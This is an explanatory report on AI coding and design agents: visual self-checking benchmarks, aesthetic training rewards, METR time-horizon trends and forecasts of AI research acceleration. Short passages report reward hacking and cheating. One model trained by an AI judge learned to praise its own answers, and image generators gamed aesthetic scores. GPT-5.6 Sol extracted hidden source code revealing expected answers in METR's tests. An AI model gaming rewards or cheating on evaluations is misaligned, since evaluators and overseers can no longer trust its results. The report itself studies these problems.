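Written rules also need upkeep. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the code consistently used another. Agents tended to follow the outdated file. The researchers propose fixing this with a sentence that tells the agent to follow the existing code and report every inconsistency it finds. Rules collected automatically can also be wrong, as were about one in seven of those that He and colleagues checked.

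*Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) distinguishes between knowledge that a reader could infer from other information and knowledge that nobody has recorded. Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens, provides an example of the first kind. Its existing code repairs certain malformed characters, and a comment explains why. In the study by He and colleagues, an agent added a new way to process text in chunks but left out the repair, and its work still passed all 18 functional checks. A better model could avoid that mistake by reading the nearby code more carefully. But if nobody had written down what Anthropic's engineer knew about the coming release, Claude could not have learned it by reading.

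## Whether AI can judge the look of its own work

An agent that writes the code for a web page can also look at the page, so in principle it can find and correct its own visual mistakes. *AUV-Bench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tested 12 models on judging, repairing and designing web pages. About 91% of the time, the best model could tell which of two versions of a page was damaged, but it named and located every fault only 24.7% of the time.

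### How an agent corrects a misaligned page

Suppose an agent has built a page with three price cards side by side, and a stray line of code pushes the third card down six pixels, out of line with the other two. To fix this, the agent has to open the page in a browser, take a screenshot, notice that the card is misaligned, change the code, and look again to decide whether it has finished.

Any of these steps can go wrong. If the page is 4,500 pixels tall and the agent looks at a copy shrunk to 1,500, the six-pixel offset becomes two pixels. If the agent notices a problem but thinks the gaps between the cards are the cause, it will change the gaps and leave the third card where it is. It might also move the first two cards down to match the third, which straightens the row but leaves too much space above it. The agent may also stop before it has fixed the fault, or keep making changes and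 damage parts that were fine.

The agent could also find this fault without looking at the page. A browser can report the position of every element, so a program can detect the misalignment from top edges of 400, 400 and 406 pixels. *WatchPoint* (2026) describes a feedback system of this kind, which clicks through the running app and compares measured properties with expected values. But measurements catch only the faults that somebody has defined. A page whose cards all line up can still be crowded or draw the eye to the wrong button.

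### AUV-Bench's four tasks

Deng and colleagues collected 1,395 web pages and wrote a set of design principles with three senior designers. They then recruited 51 professional designers to score the pages from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as layout, colour, and how well the pictures fit the text. Each page received scores from three of these 51 designers. The researchers discarded the ratings of seven designers who had given everything the same extreme score.

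In the scoring task, a model gives a page the same eight scores. For the diagnosis task, the researchers planted 1,209 faults in 660 of the pages, such as a label in a heavier typeface than its neighbours or a card out of line. The model sees the original and damaged versions, identifies the damaged one and the areas of design affected, and draws a box around each fault. In the repair task, it gets the damaged page, the code and its own diagnosis, and must fix every fault without changing anything else. In the generation task, it builds a page from a written brief and supplied text and pictures. One model judge scores the result, and another compares it with other models' pages.

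The table gives Deng and colleagues' results for the seven strongest models. The other five, which are small or specialised, scored under 1% on both complete diagnosis and repair.

| Model | Scoring: correlation with designers | Found the damaged version | Complete diagnosis | Repair | Generation: win rate | Generation: score (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56 | 91.1% | 24.7% | 75.6% | 71.5% | 3.13 |
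| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.55 | 87.6% | 19.4% | 65.5% | 78.0% | 3.17 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.57 | 83.8% | 15.2% | 57.3% | 79.5% | 3.18 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.54 | 79.5% | 9.4% | 54.7% | 78.2% | 3.04 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 0.50 | 79.6% | 4.1% | 45.0% | 62.9% | 2.78 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.54 | 81.2% | 2.9% | 70.0% | 62.5% | 3.08 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.57 | 60.8% | 0.9% | 34.2% | 57.8% | 3.09 |

The scoring results are better than they look, because the designers often disagreed with one another. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model ranked the pages exactly as the designers did, but the average of three of their ratings is so noisy that even a perfect judge would reach only about 0.8.

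The diagnosis test is harsh because a box counts only if its overlap with the true box is at least half of their combined area. Suppose a label is 100 pixels wide and 20 tall, and the model draws a box of the right size eight pixels too low. The overlap is 1,200 square pixels out of a combined 2,800, or 43%, so the answer is marked wrong. Some models may therefore detect faults that they can't outline precisely. Grok 4.6 located very few faults by this standard but repaired 70% of the pages. The paper gives no score for designers on this task.

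Still, results get much worse when a page has several faults, as a first draft probably would. Opus 5 fully diagnosed 37.4% of pages with one fault, 13.9% of those with two or three, and 1.7% of those with four to six. Its repair rate fell less steeply, from 85.9% to 51.7%.

Overall scores often don't reflect such faults. The two Qwen models gave the damaged pages the same overall score as the originals in 83.5% and 86.4% of cases. An agent that used a score like this to decide when to stop revising would often leave the faults unfixed.

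Deng and colleagues conclude from the generation scores, which run from 2.78 to 3.18, that the models' designs are only moderately good. But the scoring method pulls scores towards the middle. The judge, GPT-5.4, was too generous, so the researchers replaced each of its scores with roughly the average that designers had given to existing pages GPT-5.4 had scored the same. GPT-5.4 and the designers agreed only moderately, so the pages it scored highest included some that designers thought ordinary, and an outstanding new page would get the average for that whole group. The scores therefore can't show whether any new page was excellent.

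### Whether good judges are good designers

The four models that were best at diagnosis also had the four highest win rates in generation, although Opus 5 was first in diagnosis and fourth in generation. Skill at overall scoring predicts much less. Qwen 3.7 Plus tied for first in scoring but came last of the seven in diagnosis, repair and generation win rate. Seven models are too few to be conclusive, and a stronger model tends to be better at everything.

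Deng and colleagues also checked whether each model's correct diagnoses and successful repairs fell on the same pages. On a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect match, the seven models scored between 0.07 and 0.44. Part of this weak association may arise because pages with a single fault are easier both to diagnose and to repair.

In a further experiment, three models repaired the pages with and without their own diagnoses. When the diagnosis named the right areas of design, having it raised the success rate by 8.7 points for Qwen 3.7 Plus, 17.2 for Kimi K3 and 24.2 for Qwen 3.8 Max. When Kimi K3's diagnosis was wrong, having it lowered the success rate by 17.5 points.

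### Agents with and without screenshots

Taking away the screenshot often makes little difference. In the repair task, Kimi K3's success rate fell from 57.3% to 53.8% and Qwen 3.7 Plus's from 34.2% to 33.2%, though Qwen 3.8 Max's dropped from 54.7% to 25.3%. The models still had the code and their diagnoses, which they had made from pictures. An agent that reads the code for the three price cards may notice the stray line without a screenshot.

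Other experiments also found modest gains. In *Coding with Eyes* (2026), an agent that could see a program's interface while testing it resolved 27.64% of tasks, compared with 24.79% for one that worked from text. Showing a screenshot of the bug to the agent that wrote the fix raised this only to 28.29%, so seeing the interface helped more with finding bugs than with fixing them. In *Rendering-in-the-Loop* (2026), a small Qwen model's visual score fell from 58.05 to 54.34 when it no longer received feedback from running the page, including screenshots.

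Strong models can evidently predict much of how their code's output will look. In *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?*, GPT-6 Astra drew pictures by writing code and met 83.0% of the requirements without seeing the canvas, compared with 85.6% when it could see it. The requirements cover things like which objects appear and where, so they may miss improvements in attractiveness. But in a separate comparison of overall quality, pictures Astra made with four times the refinement budget beat the standard ones 50.5% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

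Checking screenshots can even make a model's work worse. *LiveWorkspace* (2026) had GPT-5.2 correct pages that were meant to match a given design. One round of screenshot feedback fixed 34.0% of the differences but introduced faults in 14.6 other elements per page. When the model instead received a list of specific differences, each linked to a place in the code, it introduced faults in about five. Over several rounds of screenshot feedback, the quality of the pages rose and fell. An agent can guard against this by keeping its best version so far, but it still has to judge which version is best.

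How carefully an agent looks at images may matter more than whether it looks at them. In *AnimWeb-Bench*, Zhang and Li (2026) had the coding agent Codex rebuild animated web pages from videos. Codex often shrank the video frames and tiled them, for example nine to a picture. Telling it to inspect each frame at full size as well raised its scores by 7.3% to 22.0%. Then letting it record its own page and compare the recording with the original video raised its scores for movement by another 4.0% to 7.0%, but hardly changed those for static appearance. The researchers wrote the instruction after studying how Codex had worked on the same test, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

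### Training a model to make better-looking pages

A model might also learn to make fewer visual mistakes in the first place. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a request, a program gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The reward is easy to define for code that has to pass tests and much harder for a page that has to look good. *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, uses three agents to compute it.

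One agent checks that the page's code is valid. If it is, another takes a screenshot of the whole page and has GPT-5 mark it out of 100, with 40 points for following the request, 30 for looks and readability, and 30 for structure. The last agent, which uses GPT-4o, picks the page's most important controls, tries up to three of them, and records whether each responds sensibly. The reward is

r = 0.1 × r(running) + 0.8 × r(viewing) + 0.1 × r(interacting)

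GPT-5's opinion of one picture therefore carries most of the weight.

Before reinforcement learning, the models learned by imitation from 158,000 programs that draw charts and 200,000 web pages. For each page, GPT-5 and a Qwen model each wrote a version, and GPT-5 chose the one that looked better. Reinforcement learning then used 20,000 other requests, with eight attempts at each. The table gives average scores out of 100 on the researchers' own test of 840 web design requests.

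| Model | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 73.3 | 78.1 | 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 46.3 | 78.5 | 81.2 |

Both small models matched GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, which scored 81.0. Most of the gain in the larger of the two small models came from imitation. Reinforcement learning did more for usability. The 4B model's interaction score rose from 0.62 to 1.04 with all three agents, but only to 0.71 when the reward was a single judgment of the page's output.

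GPT-5 chose the training pages, supplied most of the reward and scored the test, so higher scores could reflect better pages or just a closer match to GPT-5's scoring biases. The researchers also asked people to compare 100 pairs of pages. The 4B model won more than 55% of comparisons with two much larger open models and close to half of those with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. This is good evidence of a real improvement, although the raters were professors and graduate students, not designers.

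Newer training rewards rely less on a model's judgment. *WebGen-R1* (2026) has a vision model score only the pages that pass structural checks. *WebCoder* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model judge only for qualities that fixed checks can't test, and gives no reward if the app fails to run. This training raised a Qwen model's average score on Vision2Web, a test of building websites from screenshots, from 41.1 to 62.4.

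However, sites that the model failed to deliver scored zero, and the share it delivered rose from 48.5% to 80.3%. The average score of delivered sites fell from about 85 to 78, perhaps because the additional sites were harder. On this test, the training mainly taught the model to deliver working sites more often, not to make them look better.

### Learning the judge's taste

Training favours whatever raises the judge's score, including tricks. In early runs of *Vero* (2026), a model trained on scores from an AI judge began to praise its own answers, until the researchers gave the judge stricter instructions. According to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), image generators trained on scores for beauty or human preference learned to produce unrealistic details that scored highly. Combining several scores only partly prevented this.

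People can spot such tricks easily, but a gradual drift in taste is harder to notice. Xiao and colleagues describe their visual criterion as the effective use of modern features such as "lighting, transparency, and gradients". Gradients were also the most common stock pattern that Krebs counted on websites. Training on that criterion would favour pages with gradients, whether or not gradients suit the business.

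In *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026) test each score before using it as a reward. When a score clearly separates two pages, it must match experts' choices at least 85% of the time. It must also fall when someone breaks a design principle on a page, and recover when the page is repaired. Finally, the researchers compare pages built to trick the score with pages that experts prefer, and the score may rank the trick page higher in no more than 20% of cases. Only 7 of 16 measurements and 6 of 10 rubric criteria passed.

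During training, the researchers also track scores from experts or from a judge that isn't used for the reward. If the training judge's score rises while these independent scores stay flat, the researchers suspend that exercise until a person has reviewed it.

These precautions seem to work fairly well. Experts preferred the trained model's pages to the original model's in 60.0% of comparisons. But even with a carefully tested reward, training made the model's pages for different briefs slightly more alike. The model met all of the researchers' criteria for success except the one on variety.

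### What agreement with designers can show

Xiao and colleagues report that GPT's choices between pages matched people's 80.9% of the time, while people matched one another only 68.7% of the time. GPT could get this result without having better taste than people, by always picking the more popular page. Ignoring ties, suppose each person independently picks the more popular of two pages 80.6% of the time. Two people then agree in 0.806² + 0.194² = 68.7% of cases, while a judge that always picks the popular page agrees with each person 80.6% of the time, almost exactly the figure reported for GPT. Such a judge is useful for weeding out pages that most people dislike, but it will also reject a design that most people undervalue.

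Other automatic judges did much worse on graphic design. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), ten professional designers ranked posters, logos and other graphics from four recent image generators. None of the nine ready-made judges tested agreed with the majority of designers more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. These judges were openly available models and older scoring programs, so the best current models may do better. But matching designers' choices will become harder for any judge as the designs get closer in quality.

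Designers in that study agreed only moderately with each other. Their agreement was about twice as strong on typography, and on whether elements were placed where the brief asked, as on colour harmony. A reward based on designers' choices is therefore more reliable for typography and layout than for colour, where a majority may reflect little more than chance.

An AI judge can rank designs as designers do and still be wrong about whether any of them is good enough. Deng and colleagues had designers rate a set of pages. GPT-5.4 ranked those pages about as well as the best models in the scoring task, but its scores were on average 0.81 points higher than the designers'. A judge with that bias would typically give about 4 out of 5 to a page that designers would rate 3.2, and an agent told to stop at 4 would hand the page over as finished.

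## How fast the gap is closing

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that since 2023 the length of software tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every four months. The estimate covers mostly self-contained tasks with automatic grading. Nobody has tested successive models on whole-repository changes or interface design for nearly as long, so there is much less evidence about progress on those.

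### What a time horizon is

A METR team that included Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) proposed the measure in March 2025. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR has people with relevant expertise do the tasks and uses the average time of their successful attempts as each task's length. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the successes and failures. If a task takes a person time *t*, the model's chance of completing it is

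P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *h* is the time horizon, because P is one half when *t* equals *h*. The number *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A program looks for the values of *h* and *b* that best fit the model's results.

Suppose *h* is 16 hours and *b* is 1. The model's chance of success is then 94% on a one-hour task, 80% on a four-hour task, 50% on a 16-hour task and 20% on a 64-hour task. The same curve gives a 50% time horizon of 16 hours and an 80% time horizon of four hours. Real values are similar. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an account of METR's data as of October 2026, puts the 50% horizon of some leading models at 16 hours or more and their 80% horizon at three to four hours.

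The time horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace at a given success rate, as METR (2026) explains in a January note on the method's limits. People often mistake it for the time an agent can work alone, but the model usually finishes much faster than a person.

### A doubling every four months

METR then plots the horizons of the best models against their release dates, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same height, so a straight line means a constant doubling time. The table gives some of METR's estimates from January 2026.

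| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

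In the original data, horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the source of the table, puts the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Metavert reports that by October, METR's estimate for the period since 2023 was 129 days, with a confidence interval of 104 to 158. In the same data, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

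Part of the apparent speed-up comes from a change in the tasks METR uses to test models. On the older set, time horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023. The newer set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models had not changed.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for models as tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which makes the progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet less impressive than it looks. But horizons kept growing fast after that. They rose from 1 hour to 12 between February 2025 and February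 2026, doubling about every 97 days, though that figure rests on only two models.

### Projecting the trend to December 2026

About 300 days passed between the release of Opus 4.6 and early December. At 129 days per doubling, that is 2.3 doublings, so the best model's horizon should now be about

12 hours × 2^(300/129) ≈ 60 hours

or a week and a half of full-time work. The slow end of METR's interval gives 45 hours and the fast end 89.

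The starting value is much less certain than the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But people differ a lot in how fast they work, and a systematic error as large as that difference would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. With that error included, the projection ranges from about 20 hours to about 200. The projection also assumes that Opus 4.6 was typical of the trend, not unusually good.

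METR's January tasks can't settle how fast the gap is closing, because only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. Models also cheat, and in June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted runs that involved cheating. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

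Forecasters have still tended to guess too low. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra reconsidered that forecast after Opus 4.6 reached about half of the predicted 24 hours with most of the year left.

Another test, MirrorCode, supports the idea that models can do some jobs that take a person weeks. METR and the research group Epoch AI developed it, and 4o4-ai's *MirrorCode evidence that AI can already do some weeks long coding tasks* describes the preliminary results they published together. In the test, a model has to rebuild a program from its behaviour, so the original program determines what the copy should do, as in a migration.

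### How far real work lags behind the tests

In November, OpenAI published figures on how its agents handle work inside the company (*Research acceleration*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. The inference result is probably the most relevant to large code changes, since inference software tends to have many interdependent parts.

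A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of around three hours. METR's trend gives about 37 hours for September, 12 times as long. If AI improves as fast on real work as on the tests, its performance on real work lags about 15 months behind its performance on the tests.

METR's study of maintainers implies a similar delay. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes if success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes if it meant satisfying a maintainer. At 129 days per doubling, closing that gap takes about 11 months. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% implies a delay of eight or nine months, because the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% one. These delays overlap to an unknown extent, so they can't simply be added. Each estimate also depends on the gap staying the same multiple over time.

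The writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap is growing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he extrapolates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September and compares it with the companies' internal data. He calculates that it is 133 times OpenAI's real figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

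Some of that ratio comes from the extrapolation. To reach 26.7 hours by September, horizons would have had to double about every 66 days after Opus 4.6. METR's fitted trend gives an 80% horizon of about nine hours, 45 times OpenAI's figure.

Tasks that no agent could complete may account for more of the gap. The model in the earlier example had a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of four hours. Suppose 15% of tasks of every length are impossible, perhaps because the agent lacks permission to use a necessary system. The 50% horizon then falls to about 11 hours, but the 80% horizon falls to one. Naam discusses impossible tasks among the objections to his argument. He is right that the tests overstate what agents do in ordinary work, but four months of data from one company are too little to show that the gap keeps growing.

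### Whether progress has sped up

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

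The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

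Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

A single large improvement could also look like a faster trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data fit a jump at the first Mythos model, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. That would still be a speed-up, but a smaller one. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that one could argue from public models alone for a jump with no change of pace, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out.

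METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help with research, although it calls this judgment very uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. Readers can't examine most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic redacted it, saying the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR did disclose where it relied on redacted material.

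The finding covers tasks with clear answers, so it is more relevant to ports that a strong test suite can check than to refactorings where the agent has to decide what to change. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), looked at judgment separately and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff scored the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. Even so, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That is progress on a task that depends on judgment, but a change of grade can't be converted into a doubling time.

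### Why scores fall when tests get harder

GPT-6 Astra scores 89.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test in which agents complete tasks through a command line, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4. The second score is lower because the newer version is harder. One of its tasks, which Cognition reprints, is to write a replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, that runs at least 5,000 times faster.

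A test also becomes less informative as scores approach 100%. A model that improves from 90% to 95% has halved its failures but gained only five points. Small differences near the top may reflect faulty tasks or leaked answers, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Testers therefore replace the test, and the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones.

Testers can link scores from the old and new versions of a test by running the same models on both. METR did this with 14 models when it changed its tasks. Cognition did it with eight when it launched FrontierCode 2.0, whose reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those of version 1.1. The table lists three of those eight models and one newer model, ordered by the month by which each was available. Anthropic reported the last score in its announcement of Claude Fable 5.2.

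| Model | Available by | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | August 2026 | 44.2% | 17.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Late September 2026 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Not reported | 49.1% |

The best score on version 2.0 rose by 3.6 points in about six weeks. This is weak evidence for the rate of improvement, because Fable ranks above Opus in Anthropic's range and part of the gain may come from that difference in tier. The jump from Kimi K3 to GPT-6 Astra is even less useful, because it mostly reflects the difference between two companies.

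The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 57 points in eight months. OpenAI later found that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were faulty, but those tasks can't account for most of the gain.

No trend can be measured yet for whole-repository migrations, because Hong and colleagues tested their eight models only once, in August. Claude Opus 5 completed 5 of the 20 migrations at its best setting. Running Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 on the same 20 projects, with the same searching agents, would most directly measure how fast this gap is closing. With so few tasks, though, a rise from 5 completed migrations to 8 could easily be luck.

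### Why design has no growth rate yet

AI design work hasn't been tested for long enough to show how fast it is improving. Most of the tests date from 2026 and compare models at a single point in time. The best-known ongoing test is Design Arena, a website where visitors compare designs by different models and vote for their favorite. It keeps adding new models, so in principle it could measure progress.

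Elo ratings are only relative, so they can't show whether the newest designs are good enough for a client. If each new leader wins 60% of its comparisons with the previous one, the Elo formula puts it about 70 points higher. Five such steps would add about 350 points, and the newest model would then beat the first about 88% of the time. Voters' expectations may also rise, and a model's rating can fall because stronger rivals have joined, even if its designs are as good as before.

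Tests that include both an older and a newer model from the same company give limited and conflicting evidence of progress. In the test by Deng and colleagues, Qwen 3.8 Max repaired 54.7% of damaged web pages and Qwen 3.7 Plus repaired 34.2%. Some of that difference is probably because Qwen 3.8 Max is Alibaba's top model and Qwen 3.7 Plus is a cheaper one. Chen and colleagues had GPT-Image-2 and two versions of GPT-Image-2.5 make posters from the same briefs. One newer version scored 0.7 points higher overall than GPT-Image-2 and the other scored 0.4 points lower, so the test shows no clear progress. The scores came from an AI model that makes questionable judgments of design, so they may not reflect an improvement that designers would have seen.

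Claude Fable 5's score in the test by Guo and colleagues nearly doubled when the researchers changed the apps and the scoring. The model stayed the same, so the increase is not evidence of progress.

Edwin Morris, a designer at Jane Street, had a more encouraging experience. In well under a year, Claude went from small fixes to working features. But this is one person's experience, and Morris was also learning to use the tools during that time.

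### How much faster developers work

Developers' working speed is a measure that doesn't depend on benchmark tasks. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

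METR began a second trial later that year. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for developers who had also been in the first trial and 4% less for newly recruited developers. Both confidence intervals included the possibility that AI made no difference.

These estimates of the savings are probably too low. METR (2026) reports that 30% to 50% of the developers kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks. Suppose a developer has six small fixes and four tedious migrations that would each take the same time without AI, and AI saves 10% on each fix and 60% on each migration. The true average is 30%, but if the developer withholds the migrations, the trial finds 10%. Other developers declined to take part, so METR thinks the trial missed many of the people who use AI most.

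Another problem is that developers now run several agents at once. If three agents each work for two hours while the developer moves between them, it isn't clear how many hours of the developer's time each task took. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists the use of several agents at once among METR's reasons for changing the study design.

The change from a 19% slowdown to a probable speed-up suggests that agents became more useful during 2025. It doesn't show how fast they improved, because the second trial involved mostly different developers and a more selective set of tasks. Both trials predate the models that did the large rewrites of 2026. Those rewrites suggest far larger time savings on some jobs, but the engineers chose projects that suited agents, and no comparable team did the same work by hand.

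### Arguments for continued speed

AI's own contribution to research is the main reason to expect fast progress to continue. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how large that contribution must already be. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, so their growth rates add. If both normally grow at the same rate and compute growth doesn't change, efficiency must grow three times as fast to double the overall pace. Under Cotra's own assumptions, it must grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

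Better methods in turn depend on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of each, so tripling the pace with the same compute would take nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of about four to nine times at this step, but a final estimate of about ten, because faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner and each further gain takes more work. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. If better models speed up research further, coding agents could improve faster than the present trend.

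That effect is also a reason to expect a slowdown, because AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace. Cotra expects that it can keep growing. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

An early 2026 essay, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning, the source of much recent progress in coding, took up more of companies' training compute. A company that uses 2% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold and still use only 20%. Once the share reaches half, reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the company's total compute. The argument has merit, but METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the slowdown had not arrived by October.

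Cost may also limit how quickly other companies benefit. Udinmwen reports that some researchers' agents use up to $23,000 of compute a day. The Bun rewrite averaged $15,000 a day, and few teams could justify that for long. Prices for a given level of ability have tended to fall, so cost is more likely to delay the gains than prevent them.

### Why the last stretch may be slower

Even if models improve steadily, the share of large changes they complete will not rise steadily. If an agent had a 98% chance of handling each of F Prime's 244 files correctly, and its mistakes were independent, it would get the whole change right less than 1% of the time. The table shows how that success rate changes as the agent's error rate per file keeps halving.

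| Errors per file | Chance of a completely correct change |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.5% | 29% |
| 0.25% | 54% |
| 0.125% | 74% |
| 0.0625% | 86% |

At first, halving the error rate barely changes the completion rate. Then the completion rate rises quickly, and after that each halving adds less. The best agents in the test by Hong and colleagues, at 25%, may be near the start of the fast part. If so, ordinary progress would soon produce large gains. But an engineer who trusts an agent to work unsupervised cares most about the last part, and reaching 99% in this example would take an error rate of about 0.004% per file, roughly eight halvings from 1%.

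Real mistakes aren't independent, and some don't become rarer as models improve. A better agent can search more thoroughly for forgotten files and test its work for longer, but it can't infer an unwritten release plan from code that contains no trace of it. If one large change in ten depends on information missing from the code, agents working alone will complete at most about 90% of large changes correctly, except by luck. To do better, they would have to notice what they are missing and ask someone, which most coding benchmarks don't let them do.

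Design work has a similar limit when success depends on a particular client's taste or on facts about users that nobody has collected. Training is also slower when results take weeks or months to appear. An agent can learn from a test suite within minutes whether a port works, but a company may need weeks of customer data to learn whether a new booking screen is better.
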